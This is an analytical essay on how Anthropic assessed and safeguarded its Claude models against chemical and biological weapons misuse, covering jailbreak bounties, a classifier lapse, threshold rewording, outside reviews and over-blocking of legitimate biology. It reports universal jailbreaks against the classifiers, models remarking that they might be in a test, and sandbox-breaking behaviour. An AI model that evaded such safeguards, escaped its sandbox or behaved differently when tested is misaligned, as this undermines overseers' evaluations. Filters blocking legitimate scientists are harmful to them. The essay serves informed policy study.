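Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed. The company attributed this to its limited knowledge of attackers, the dispute over the role of hands-on skill, and the use of substitute tasks in testing. More testing of the same kind would not have solved any of these problems.

Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from its models in this category as "very low but not negligible". It cited Righetti's model as preliminary evidence that AI could raise the likelihood of an attack, but gave no probability of its own. Its rating depended mainly on the argument that the safeguards worked. Anthropic expected someone without training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly would not help much.

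The company had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. It then found no publicly known ones in more than six months, although it offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and averaged over 100 active testers a month. Its testers did find some privately, and the company took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

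How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker needs help throughout a long project or only for a single long session. If a jailbreak works one day in ten, the first attacker is cut off nine days out of ten, while the second only has to wait for a day when it works. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be confident which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic later discovered a much larger gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out even an attacker with basic training. An automated search of the conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came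 from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But its Risk Report of August 2026 raised the February risk rating from very low to low, and said that other undiscovered problems were now more likely. The correction was to f, the share of risk that the safeguards removed, and no test of the model's biological knowledge could have revealed the need for it.

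### A different burden for new weapons

The February report used a less cautious standard for weapons that nobody has yet developed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational tasks and the lower threshold on all six. In a trial with experts, however, the plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger.

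Despite mixed results, Anthropic concluded that the model could not substantially help a well-resourced team develop new weapons. It rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty" and listed continued monitoring as the only current measure against this threat, although the classifiers for known weapons were also running. Mixed results on known weapons had instead led it to add new safeguards.

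The expert trial reasonably supports that judgement, since the model failed it by a wide margin. But Anthropic admitted that it had not worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for new weapons. Without that analysis, nobody can say whether the trial should outweigh the tests on which the model beat the experts.

### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not

By spring 2026, the uncertainty about known weapons had largely gone. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, the company's threshold for help with such weapons. The model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic kept the classifiers, the rewards for finding jailbreaks and the vetting of exempt users, and again rated the remaining risk as very low.

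Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, met CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. It based the CB-2 finding mainly on experts' opinions of the model's strategic judgement and originality. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* notes that the company still added safeguards against both kinds of threat.

Anthropic's finding that its models have not crossed the CB-2 threshold also depends on a May 2026 rewording, which replaced "significantly help" with a requirement that a model substitute for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models may give such attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic would have found it much harder to reach the same finding under the old wording.

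The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording ignores other ways of developing such weapons. He expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. He would prefer them to keep to the original threshold even when that has drawbacks, because a commitment made in advance is meant to stop them from rationalising before a launch. Anthropic's safeguards for Mythos 5 fit his expectation, since the company acted on a danger that its own threshold did not cover.

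In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking attempts to misuse its models, including for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The company said its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, it said "we cannot make that same assurance", as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. So the company had found that its models did not meet CB-2, but could not rule out that they would meaningfully help the kind of user CB-2 is about.

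### Do outsiders reach the same finding?

Outside reviewers who read the published evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably did not reach CB-2, though they were concerned about how few experts had taken part. They also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model. They estimated that Anthropic gave the human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model.

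The reviewers' agreement is good evidence that the conclusion follows from what Anthropic published, but they had no private data and ran no tests of their own, so it does little to show that the conclusion is true. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, but disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

The reviewers want an independent assessor to see all the data behind such a finding, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. For a description of how this could work, they cite SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic Risk Report. SecureBio has experience protecting tests from manipulation. It keeps some questions private, compares models' scores on those with their scores on the others, and gives developers only summary results so that they can't train a model on particular tasks. However, it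 also wrote some of the tests Anthropic uses and advised the company on its threat models. If those threat models are wrong, a SecureBio reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

Outside reviewers may still reject a developer's reasoning after seeing more of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about a different part of the February report, on AI systems that automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk. The review did not cover biology, and the rating could still be correct even though the argument for it was inadequate. But people who had only the published material on Mythos 5.1 could not check Anthropic's reasoning against non-public evidence as METR did.

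Proving that a capability is absent may also be getting harder. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models remarked more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model performs differently when it detects a test, a low score is weaker evidence that the danger is absent.

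### What precaution costs biologists

Even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten out of a million conversations about biology come from would-be attackers. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the other conversations will block about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic's experience suggests that many of its early blocks were unnecessary. In August 2026, it cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of its strongest model, by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons. In November it released Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so,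 the blocks it removed had stopped requests without adding protection, but outsiders have only the company's statement to rely on.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. This restriction is much broader than the Opus 4 classifiers, which covered a "narrow class" of information, and it affects many more legitimate scientists. Developers struggle to draw a narrower line because legitimate scientists and people who intend harm can make the same request. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. The Western Journal reports that most were ordinary civilian science and that some could also have had military uses.

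One reply to this objection is graded access, which bases a user's permissions on who they are as well as what they ask. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers it, so the scientist gets a less capable assistant rather than a refusal. Organisations can also apply for the less restricted Mythos model through a life sciences verification programme. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people from the classifiers. A few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting government staff with security clearances.

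Graded access lowers C, the cost of the safeguards, but every exemption can also lower f. An attacker might get a job at an exempt company or steal an employee's credentials. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted only the individuals at large organisations who need it, rather than everyone there. This limit is sensible, but the company still has to vet people well. In spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. An outsider reported the gap, and Anthropic closed it on the day it found out.

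### Whether the safeguards ever come off

Critics can fairly ask whether "cannot rule out" is a temporary finding or a permanent one. In May 2025, Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further tests cleared the model. By February 2026, the company had not cleared it. Anthropic had also stopped running its expensive planning trials on models at least as capable as Opus 4, and now gives those models the stricter protections automatically. It still runs the trials on weaker models that might not need the protections. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the company is no longer collecting the evidence that could clear its stronger models.

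In September 2025 the stronger protections applied only to the Opus 4 family, but by February 2026 they also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which are cheaper models for everyday use. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 remained under the basic protections, but it had scored 0.76 on a virology task with a threshold of 0.8, so a slightly better successor might need the stronger ones.

A developer could in principle use a laboratory trial to rule out a danger from a model. Hong and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models was consistent with AI enabling at most about seven extra novices in every hundred to succeed. If a developer had promised to add safeguards once that number reached ten, the trial would have supported removing them from those models. But developers had already released stronger models by the time the results appeared. The finding for the strongest models then changed from "cannot rule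 out" to "probably crossed", which is a better reason to keep the safeguards than uncertainty was.

For weaker models, a precaution could still become permanent. A developer can reduce this risk by stating, when it adds a safeguard, which result would lead it to remove the safeguard. Anthropic did not name such a result for Opus 4.

### Warnings below the threshold

With a single threshold, a developer must make one large decision on unclear evidence. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement then bias developers towards finding that a model has "not crossed" the threshold, and recommends intermediate warning levels. A developer could attach a less burdensome safeguard to a low level and a more burdensome one to a higher level. This follows from the break-even rule, because in the invented example the narrow filter is justified at 1/65 of the probability needed to justify adding the broad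 block.

Warning levels are useful only if a developer has decided what to do when a model reaches one. Anthropic had lower and upper thresholds for its six computational biology tasks. Opus 4.6 passed all the lower ones, and no new safeguard followed. Levels can also be too low to give a warning. Even Anthropic's models under basic protections beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the company now reports those scores only to show the trend.

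A developer can also take precautions before it has a model to test. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that at the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next leading model from November to January. The company wanted to improve its safeguards against theft and its alignment work, and said no incident had prompted the delay. The decision was not specifically about biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.
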